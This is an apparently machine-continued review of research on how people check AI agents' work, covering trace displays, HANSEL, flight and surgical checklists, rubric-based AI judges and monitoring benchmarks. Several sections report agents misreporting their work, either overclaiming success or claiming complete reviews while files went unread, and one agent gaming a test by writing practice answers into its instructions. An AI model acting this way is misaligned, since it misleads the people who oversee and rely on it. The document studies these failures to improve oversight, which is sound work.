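People using the specification also took the longest and went back to the full trace most often. The specification's higher catch rate could mean that the lists made errors easier to find, or only that people spent longer looking. The times include thinking aloud and typing reasons, so they can't be used to predict how long a real review would take.

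Participants preferred the specification overall and ranked the ordinary trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first. One person valued the specification because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find". Others found the specification hard to follow without the sequence of events.

### The controlled test

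The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had one of three marks:

- a green check mark if the agent had met it;
- a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information to tell;
- a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Each requirement and assumption came with a short explanation and icons that linked to the supporting screenshot or line of the trace. The researchers again prepared everything by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark.

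Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. They were right in 35 of 48 judgements (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new interface. The next table shows the results separately for right and wrong answers, using counts calculated from the published averages.

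| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Seconds to accept a wrong answer | 252 | 234 |
| Seconds to accept a right answer | 208 | 211 |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
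| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface. They were slightly more accurate with it only because they accepted two more correct answers. They also caught errors 41 seconds faster, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

The change in confidence matters more for a review process. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an employer could have caught some errors by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were equally confident in both, so this safeguard would not have worked. However, the evidence that confidence in wrong answers rose is weak, because the interval for the increase only just excludes zero.

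Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. A reviewer with 30 seconds would not have time to do that and would depend much more on the marks.

### HANSEL: returning the reviewer to the agent's pages

A summary can take the reviewer back to the pages the agent used instead of describing what the agent did. In *HANSEL*, Zhang and Nam (2026) present a system that does this automatically. They first marked the steps in 45 recorded agent runs that someone would need to trace or check the answer. Only 150 of 592 steps (25%) qualified. In 16 of the runs, a single page visit supported the answer, although the agent had visited about five pages. The agents used 2025 models that got only about 40% of such tasks right, and newer agents may take fewer wasted steps.

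HANSEL prepares its summary in four stages:

1. A program groups consecutive steps at the same web address into page visits.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the agent's answer and the page visits. It selects the smallest set of pages needed to trace or check the answer, leaving out home pages, cookie notices, blocked pages and abandoned searches. When several steps build up a search or filter, it keeps the step that shows the finished state.
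3. The model copies the exact words or settings that matter on each page. Its instructions forbid it to paraphrase them or to revise the agent's answer.
4. A program opens each live page, repeats the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling, and highlights the copied words.

HANSEL reopens the results page with the agent's settings in place, which an ordinary link might not do. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park. With the page restored, the reviewer can see the wrong location, change it and find the right apartment without starting again.

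Across 96 runs, 80% of the pages HANSEL selected were ones the researchers had marked as evidence (precision), and it found 86% of all the pages they had marked (recall). It reduced 497 page visits to 227. Of the 532 passages it highlighted, 84% were both visible on the page and relevant. Some of the others were reasoning that the model had presented as page text.

The researchers measured HANSEL's recall against the pages they had marked as the basis for the agent's answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the agent never opened the page that would have shown its mistake, HANSEL could have perfect recall and still give the reviewer no sign of the error.

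Fourteen people then used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links for four others. Both interfaces included the full log of steps. The agent's answer was right in half the tasks. Participants had up to five minutes to submit the correct answer, so they had to fix errors as well as notice them.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
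| Seconds per task, when the final answer was correct | 168 | 130 |
| Effort, when the final answer was correct (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, all tasks (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is well supported. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it was 43 seconds on correctly answered tasks and 45 seconds on all tasks. The gain in accuracy was only four answers out of 56, which could be chance. Zhang and Nam report confidence for all tasks together, so it is unclear how much of the rise in confidence was justified. They found that some participants confidently submitted wrong answers after using HANSEL.

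Highlighting could cause such mistakes. One participant saw that the agent had selected the student option, which HANSEL had highlighted, and said, "so I just trusted it immediately". Seeing one condition met can stop a reviewer from checking the others, such as the city. Other participants used the pages as a starting point for their own search, especially after noticing an earlier mistake by the agent.

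The test also favoured HANSEL in one respect, because Zhang and Nam left out tasks about restaurants and gyms. In pilots of those tasks, agents had skipped the review and map sites that people expected to consult, so HANSEL had little useful evidence to show.

### The aquarium membership in each design

None of these studies showed people the same wrong answer in every design. But we can work out what each display would reveal about two of the agent's mistakes in the aquarium task, where it estimated the child's ticket price and left the box for Washington residents unticked.

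| | Estimated child's price | Resident box left unticked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | One line among many actions | Visible if the reviewer opens the right screenshot |
| Flowchart | Easily hidden in a box such as "find ticket prices" | Visible if the reviewer opens the right screenshot |
| Citation | Visible if the paragraph admits the estimate | Visible if the cited screenshot includes the box |
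| Specification | Marked as unknown, if the agent admits the estimate | Listed as an assumption |
| HANSEL | No highlighted price for the child | Visible on the restored page, where the reviewer can tick it |

The specification works best for residency because it states the choice, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice an empty box. It is less reliable for the estimated price, because the requirement gets a green check mark if the agent reports the estimate as a price it found.

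HANSEL doesn't depend on the agent's honesty in the same way, since it can't highlight a price that doesn't appear on any page. The reviewer must still notice that a highlight is missing. HANSEL flags an answer when it can't trace it to any page, but this answer would come with several pages of genuine prices. HANSEL also opens the live website, so for an aquarium whose prices change daily, the reviewer might see a different price from the one the agent used.

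A better instruction can remove the need for part of the summary. Both research teams also used a similar question about membership of the Seattle Children's Museum. Magentic-UI's agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it checked the museum's prices, which were all on one page. At the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state. Zhang and Nam included "living in Washington State" in their version of the question, so the reviewer had no assumption about residency to catch.

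### Finding facts in a trace

Two other studies tested whether a better display helps people understand what an agent did. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and terminal commands separately, with a timeline of how long each activity took. Eight people used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one trace, and the agent's standard dashboard to answer the same number about another. Both displays contained the same kinds of information.

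Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Excluding one person who scored 50% with the dashboard would raise its average to about 84%.

Participants answered questions by looking up facts, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, but a reviewer has to judge whether the work is acceptable. One of the four traces would have been a good test of that judgement. The agent had broken the task's rules by writing the answers to its practice questions into its final instructions, and it scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether participants would have approved that run.

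Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a similar advantage in a study with 20 people of VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Participants answered 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with ordinary logs, and took 44 seconds instead of 100. For some questions, they knew there was an error and had to say where it was or what had caused it. Deciding whether there is an error at all is harder, so these scores probably overstate how well people would do in a review.

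### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the Microsoft study of three designs, people who accepted wrong answers most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest catch rate.

A reviewer can judge an agent's plan from general knowledge. For example, comparing a membership with day tickets involves looking up both prices, multiplying the ticket price by the number of visits, and subtracting to find the difference. To check whether the agent read the right price, however, the reviewer has to open the page. The plan is therefore the easiest part to check, but a sound plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent that misreads a price follows the same plan as one that reads it correctly.

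A calculation with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of the runs with wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.0%.

The reviewer has learned almost nothing, but may feel that the check is done.

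A short outline of the agent's process can help people notice a missing step. One participant correctly rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by parents because the flowchart had no step in which the agent read the reviews to check whether the writers had children. To find an error within a step, however, people need to see the evidence for that step.

Written reasoning can persuade people in a similar way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Groups of 25 saw different material with the answers, such as the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

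| | Answer only | Model's reasoning | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54% | 54% | 58% | 47% |

In these figures, the model's reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers, although the paper concludes that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. People's ratings of the reasoning are clearer evidence that it persuaded them. When they found it helpful, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 36% of the answers correct, and 67% of their judgements were right. As in the earlier experiment with Wikipedia claims, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides, but with about 100 judgements in each cell, these differences could be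 due to chance.

People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Agreement with the model's answer influenced their trust most, even when the reasoning was flawed, and participants who agreed more detected fewer errors.

### Green check marks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that requirements wrongly marked as met helped raise people's confidence, because the green check marks were easy to see. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". The researchers did not test the interface without the marks, so the highlights, explanations or tidier layout could also have raised confidence.

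Studies of other kinds of checks support the suspicion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed the automatic checks, and some contained a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily found the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run only general checks that could not have exposed the problem. They seem to have taken a passed check as a sign that they could stop looking.

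The automatic fact-checker in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* shows that a ready-made verdict can be misleading. It was right in 44 of 45 checks of accurate claims but in only 12 of 29 checks of misleading ones, and it marked most of the other 17 as verified. Its users did slightly better on the misleading claims, getting 15 of 29 right. A reviewer who tried the tool mainly on accurate claims would have concluded that it was almost perfect.

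*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that a tutor had checked, found that students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the material themselves. That was reasonable while the tutor checked carefully, but the label would look the same if the checks became hurried. The study recommends recording what someone checked, who did it and when. In the aquarium summary, a line such as "child aged 5: no price found, agent used its own estimate" would take little more room than a check mark and would show the reviewer where to look.

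For all these summaries, a person or program must also choose which requirements and assumptions to include. The Microsoft researchers chose them by hand. An automatic version could omit the decisive requirement or assumption. Separate benchmarks test how well models find consequential decisions in a trace.

### What 8 to 20 people can show

A small study can establish that a problem occurs and suggest why. One is enough to show that reviewers can overlook an estimated price, or that a summary based on the trace can repeat the trace's mistakes. *TraceView* (2026), which describes a display for agents that repair software, states that it included its five participants to get feedback on the design. The researchers did not attempt a statistical test.

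Small studies can also detect large differences in speed if each person uses both displays. In the AgentGUI study, all eight participants were faster with the new interface on questions about how the agent had spent its time. If the interface made no difference, the chance of all eight being faster with the same display would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%.

Accuracy is much harder to measure, because each judgement is only right or wrong. In the controlled Microsoft test, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 28 percentage points worse with the new interface to 28 points better. For HANSEL's overall accuracy, the same calculation gives a range of about 8 points worse to 22 points better. These results are too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement or a harmful decline, so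 they don't show that the summaries leave accuracy unchanged. A reliable claim about accuracy needs a far larger sample.

Future experiments would need more wrong answers as well as more participants. The controlled Microsoft test and HANSEL's study each used only four different wrong answers. If one display happened to make the error in one of those answers obvious, testing a thousand reviewers would measure that advantage precisely but would not show whether it held for other errors.

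## Trials of checklists in surgery, aviation and software

In the controlled Microsoft test of agent interfaces, each item on the requirements list linked to evidence. An ordinary checklist helps people remember steps but doesn't give them evidence.

Whether a checklist prevents errors depends on why people make them. The question "Does every figure cover three months?" can help a reviewer of the nine-figure brief who would otherwise forget to check the periods. It only takes a few seconds away from a reviewer who remembers but has no time to open the filing. People in aviation and surgery have far more experience with when checklists help than people who review AI output.

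### Rules from the flight deck

In the late 1980s, three aircraft crashed in the United States within 15 months, and investigators attributed each crash partly to misuse of a checklist. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for NASA, drew on observations of 42 crews, interviews with pilots, and accident and incident reports. It gives 16 guidelines for designing and using checklists.

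Pilots use checklists in two main ways. With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads out each item, and the other carries it out and announces the result. With a do-then-confirm list, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to verify the most important settings. Steve Grossi's *The Checklist Manifesto*, a set of notes on the surgeon Atul Gawande's book of that name, recommends read-and-do lists for emergencies and for procedures where the order of steps is critical. Most airlines prefer do-then-confirm lists because they give the crew two chances to get each setting right. If an interruption makes a crew skip an item on a read-and-do list, nothing later in the procedure will reveal the omission.

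Reviewing a finished AI draft resembles confirming completed steps against a checklist, except that the reviewer usually has not done the work. Pilots have already set the controls themselves, so their list is a second check. If a reviewer's list omits an item, perhaps nobody has checked it.

One airline's checklist for starting the engines, taxiing and taking off in a DC-9-50 had 81 items, and its pilots worried that crews on short routes were not using it properly. Two airlines flying the Boeing 757 required 50 and 13 items for roughly the same phase. The Air Transport Association, an industry body, recommended listing only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operations. This test is close to the one for a minimal review summary, but Degani and Wiener doubted that people would ever agree on which items pass it, and noted that legal departments always want to include the doubtful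 ones.

Short checklists may have a weakness too, which is that crews rely on memory instead of using them. Two of the six crews that Degani watched flying the 757 completed a leg without using the flight-phase checklists. Degani and Wiener suspect that this happened because the list was short. But both legs were also short, came at the end of the day and were flown by the first officer, so there are other possible causes.

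Checklist items should follow the layout of the cockpit and the order of events outside it, but the most critical items should come first even if that breaks the sequence, because the chance of an interruption grows as the crew works down the list. Delta Flight 1141 crashed after taking off without its flaps extended. The flaps item came late in the taxi checklist, after the delayed start of an engine. The tower cleared the aircraft towards the runway within 15 seconds of the crew beginning that engine start, and the crew hurried through the remaining items.

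A paper list also gives no reminder of a postponed item. During preflight checks, one crew at Denver noticed that the aircraft had not yet been fueled for the trip, continued with the rest of the list, and remembered the fuel about ten minutes after take-off. A reviewer who postpones checking a doubtful figure needs a visible mark beside it.

The reply to a checklist item should state what the pilot sees, such as "altimeters 30.10". Replies such as "checked" or "set" are too easy to give without looking. A tired crew once answered "checked and set" when the instruments still showed the speed for their previous landing, and they noticed the mistake only during the take-off run.

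Stating the value does not always help. On Flight 1141, the first officer gave the expected reply about the flaps less than a second after the question, although the flaps were not extended. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they often answered from habit or saw the setting they expected to see. A good item therefore needs an answer that changes from case to case, such as a revenue figure that differs in every brief, because a reviewer can recite a fixed answer like "three months" from habit.

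These guidelines come from observation and accident reports, which can show how lists fail but not how many errors a better list would prevent. Wiener had told accident investigators that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. One of the few experiments the report describes used a flight simulator to compare a paper checklist with a computer checklist that monitored the aircraft's settings. Crews made fewer errors with the computer version but took longer.

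### The surgical checklist and its two large studies

The World Health Organization (WHO) borrowed from aviation when it designed a checklist for operating theatres. According to Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010), in *Perspectives in quality*, the designers wanted only "killer items", steps that staff often overlook and that put the patient at high risk if missed. Every item had to cover a problem that staff could correct. The list has 19 items, divided among three natural pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The designers aimed for 60 to 90 seconds in most situations.

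Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded patient outcomes, introduced the checklist with lectures, written materials and direct guidance, and then recorded outcomes for later patients in the same operating rooms. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist.

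Many countries adopted the checklist soon afterwards. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, which gave researchers a chance to test it outside a volunteer programme. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months afterwards at 101 hospitals, adjusting for differences in patients and operations.

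| | WHO study, before | WHO study, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths and complications fell sharply in the WHO study but did not change significantly in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death in Ontario ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study but not a modest benefit. If the observed fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the later period.

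### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who concluded that the list "was not actually used". Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Leape argued that whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked.

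Records from other hospitals make this plausible. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal left the WHO list blank in 38% of emergency operations. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory list in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose list was complete and did not fall for other patients. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because staff may skip the list when a patient is in serious trouble.

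Gawande, who helped design the WHO checklist, also suspected that teams were using it poorly. In his reply, published in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he argued that a government order achieves little unless surgical teams also change how they work. He pointed to Scotland, where deaths fell by an average of 0.06% a year in the three years after full adoption. If that means percentage points, the fall is about the same as Ontario's, which was not statistically significant. Scotland had no comparison group either.

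Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* also lists Gawande's objections that the study included too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough and that too little time had passed after adoption. The study's results weigh against some of these objections. Deaths did not fall significantly among emergency patients (from 4.51% to 4.12%) or patients admitted to hospital (from 1.71% to 1.58%), and using longer or shorter periods gave similar results.

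Alternatively, the WHO study may have overstated the benefit. Staff knew they were being studied, and people often do better when they know this (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the improvement, but staff without an observer still knew about the study. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

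Two of the WHO hospitals illustrate the difficulty. At one, the share of patients who received needed antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% before the list to 96% afterwards, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. There the list corrected a common omission that could cause these infections. At another, staff were already completing all six measured safety steps for 94.1% of patients before the list. That share rose only to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Fewer omissions of those six steps could not explain this fall, which may have come from better teamwork, closer attention during the study or chance.

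Ontario's hospitals may also have had fewer missed steps to correct. Their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the WHO hospitals' rate after it, though the patients were very different. About 61% of Ontario's operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the WHO study.

Nobody observed whether Ontario's surgical teams made the checks, so the data don't show whether the checklist was ineffective or simply not used. An employer who introduces a checklist for AI output could avoid this problem by planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. A record of ticked boxes would not show whether reviewers had made the checks or whether the checks worked.

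### A randomised trial in simulated emergencies

Stronger evidence comes from a trial of checklists for crises during surgery, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial, which Alexander Arriaga and colleagues first published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams worked through emergencies in a realistic simulator. Medical Xpress (2013) gives the total as 106 emergencies. The researchers randomly assigned each team to manage half its emergencies with the checklists available and half from memory.

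Physicians watched recordings and scored whether the teams completed 47 key steps. Every team did better with the lists, and overall the teams missed 6% of steps with them and 23% without them. After adjustment for the hospital, the emergency and practice during the day, the relative risk of missing a step with the lists was 0.28 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42).

Because each team worked both with and without the lists, differences between teams cannot explain this result. The trial measured whether people carried out recommended steps, which the lists gave them, and could not measure whether more patients would survive. Some participants put the lists down partway through an emergency, and Gawande and colleagues warn that people may not use the lists just because they are in the operating room.

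The trial tested checklists in conditions where they should work best, because emergencies are rare, stress disrupts memory, and the teams knew how to carry out each step once reminded. Reviewers of AI output are in a similar situation when they forget to check which period a figure covers. But when a figure looks right and the evidence is in another document, reviewers who remember to check must still find that evidence and compare it with the figure.

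### Checklists for finding faults in software

Software review is closer to that second situation, since a reviewer has to find faults in somebody else's work. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) asked 48 graduate students to look for faults in specifications, the documents that state what a program must do. Some students searched in any way they liked, some used a checklist, and some followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault.

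Students who used the checklist found no more faults than those who searched freely, but students who used scenarios found more than either group. They found more of the faults that their scenario targeted and no fewer of the others. The checklist listed the kinds of fault that might exist, while each scenario also included instructions for how to look for them.

A later experiment on code review produced less clear results. *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* (2022), by Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, compared unaided review, a checklist, and a guided checklist that split the review into smaller steps and left out irrelevant material. The guided checklist seemed to help more with a simple review and the ordinary checklist with a complex one, but the researchers found no strong overall link between guidance and performance.

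The checklist showed some potential to reduce cognitive load, but participants who reported a higher load tended to perform better. A reviewer who skims the code may report a low load and find nothing, so an aid that makes review feel easier may not make it more accurate. Most participants had little or no experience with code review and found few defects, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

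### Which items decide a verdict on AI output

People who evaluate AI output often answer separate yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024), people who scored AI answers agreed with one another slightly more when they had a checklist written by an AI model for each task. Their agreement score rose from 0.194 to 0.256, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This does not show that their scores became more accurate, since a list can lead everyone to overlook the same error. People may also fail to apply a list they have been given. Most participants in the emissions experiment missed the value that broke a displayed rule.

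More detailed evidence about individual checklist items comes from machine judges, AI models that grade other models' output. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists of different lengths on 160 AI answers and summaries. Human annotators had judged half of them faithful to their sources and found unsupported statements in the other half. An output passed only if it passed every check.

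| Checks given to the AI judge | Faithful outputs passed | Unfaithful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| None, one overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The first three checks caught more errors with little downside. The next seven caught at most a few more but made the judge reject nearly half of the faithful outputs that the three-item list had passed. One of these seven checks required the judge to fail an output for any inference the source did not directly state, although answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference.

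A checklist can reject many good outputs even when each item looks reasonable. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs will pass all ten. In a separate test on security reports, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

To find out which items matter, Asgari and colleagues record which checks fail each output. If *k* checks fail it, each receives 1/*k* of the credit for a wrong output or 1/*k* of the blame for a right one. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. They illustrate it with four checks and five outputs:

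| Output | Checks that fail it |
|---|---|
| First wrong output | A |
| Second wrong output | A and B |
| Third wrong output | B, C and D |
| First right output | D |
| Second right output | None |

Check A must stay, because only A catches the first wrong output. Removing D lets the first right output pass, and the remaining checks still catch every wrong output that D caught. After that, either B or C can go, but removing both would let the third wrong output through. The shortest list that works is therefore A with B, or A with C. An item can be unnecessary while another item catches the same error, then become necessary once that other item is removed, so the maker should repeat the deletion test after each removal.

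A check that has never caught anything may still be needed, because it might guard against a rare error that the trial outputs did not contain. In the security reports, one open question was whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Each test environment had only one example of that kind of omission, so a rule based only on credit for catching errors allowed the question to be deleted. Without it, the judge caught only 25% to 50% of such omissions.

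Asking an AI model to tidy the list did not solve the problem. Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught an error that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report. The models also added requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. Showing a model 36 reports with the right verdicts worked much better. One revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80% and still caught every error the list had caught before.

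Anthropic's Claude models did the judging in all of these results, and no people used the lists. A person might skip items or weigh them together. The AI judge was less strict when it read the same ten checks as a single paragraph, passing 75% of the faithful outputs. Each extra item also takes people time, so the best list for people could be shorter than these results suggest.

### Criteria drift

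The right checklist items can be hard to choose before seeing any output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people create automatic checks for AI output. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the researchers called criteria drift.

Suppose a reviewer starts with the checklist item "Does each revenue figure match the filing?" The tenth draft rounds 1,300.4 to 1,300, so the reviewer decides that rounding is acceptable. The twentieth gives a figure in thousands where the others use millions, so the reviewer adds a units check. Both changes are sensible, but the reviewer has not checked the units in the first nineteen drafts.

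The same process can also lower the standard without anyone deciding to. A reviewer who has seen many unclear source references may stop objecting to them. Both kinds of change make it hard to compare approvals from the beginning of a week with those from the end.

The maker can learn much of this before any approvals depend on the list by trying it on a batch of old drafts. The WHO designers also tried each version of the surgical list with one team, and found that some steps they had considered self-evident were unclear. After a trial, the maker can fix the wording, date each later change and recheck earlier drafts when a new item concerns a serious error. Asgari and colleagues recommend protecting items based on human judgements from automatic revision, because the models in their experiments often removed them.

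### Rewriting "check for accuracy"

"Check for accuracy" is a poor item for the nine-figure brief. It doesn't say which figure to check, where to look or what would count as a failure, and a reviewer can tick it after rereading the page. A better version covers one figure:

> **Company B, revenue for the three months ended June 30.** Type the number from the quoted line of Company B's filing. Is it the same as the number in the brief?

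The summary must print the quoted line and its column heading directly below the question, because finding them in the filing would take much longer than ten seconds. The reviewer then reads one number, types it and compares it with the brief's figure, which should stay hidden until the reviewer has typed the number, to prevent copying. Typing the number makes it harder to answer from habit, as saying "30.10" does for a pilot.

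If the quoted line is the right one, this item would expose every kind of error Lijo planted except a wrong margin. A margin needs a different item that shows operating income, revenue and the result of dividing the first by the second. Nine such items at ten seconds each would take 90 seconds, half the time available. Ten seconds is a design target that the maker should test with real reviewers.

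If the numbers differ, the reviewer has already typed the correction. Objecting to the draft then takes little more effort than accepting it.

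## Benchmarks of whether a summary is complete and accurate

The question about Company B's revenue helps a reviewer catch an error only if the right line is printed below it. If the summary shows the wrong line or leaves out the faulty figure, a reviewer who reads only the summary will approve the error. Each of the four main ways to produce a summary has its own weakness.

| Who or what prepares the summary | How it fails |
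|---|---|
| The AI that did the work | Leaves out or misstates what it did |
| A second model that reads the record | Overlooks problems or raises false alarms |
| A program that extracts material by fixed rules | Finds only what the author of the rules foresaw |
| A model that picks passages from the sources | Picks genuine passages that don't establish the answer |

### What agents report about their own work

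An agent's closing report is a summary that takes no extra effort to obtain. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the record of the work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

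In one conversation, a developer complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time for the program to use them. But the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run, because each began with a comment. The developer discovered that the fix had failed only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

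Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Most (69%) overstated how well the task had gone. Others misreported what the agent had observed, relied on evidence about something else or gave a faulty technical explanation. On average, dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing.

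A report can also be true but leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions averaging 61 tool calls each. The agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven, or five or six per session. This is not a fault in itself, because many actions don't deserve a mention. But the share of actions mentioned was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so reviewers can't use it as a warning sign. The further the work strayed from the agent's original plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the work.

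In the tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Runs with misleading reports were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file. A program could detect these gaps by comparing the required files with those the agent opened.

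Users also encounter agents that misstate their own actions. Such cases make up 10.3% of the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. The percentage doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the study includes only failures that someone discovered and wrote about.

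### Checking the report with a second model

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compares each claim in a report with the record. They measured it with macro-F1. F1 combines precision *P* (here, the share of flags that are right) and recall *R* (the share of unfaithful reports that get a flag) as

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful reports and the F1 for faithful ones. If 37% of reports are unfaithful, a detector that called every report faithful would be right 63% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only about 39%.

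FaithDetector scored 93% on 419 reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. So telling the model which kinds of discrepancy to look for seems to help considerably, much as scenarios helped the students inspect software specifications.

Checking the claims in a report can't reveal what the report omits. An agent that truthfully described six of its 61 actions would pass, even if one of the other 55 had deleted the user's data.

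### AgentMonBench: three tests of what a monitor finds

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test for omissions more directly. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, measures whether a model acting as a monitor can find the decisions in software work that a user ought to check. It has three sets of 100 cases:

- SpecGAP tests for omitted requirements. The researchers deleted about five requirements from each task document and left the finished code alone. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
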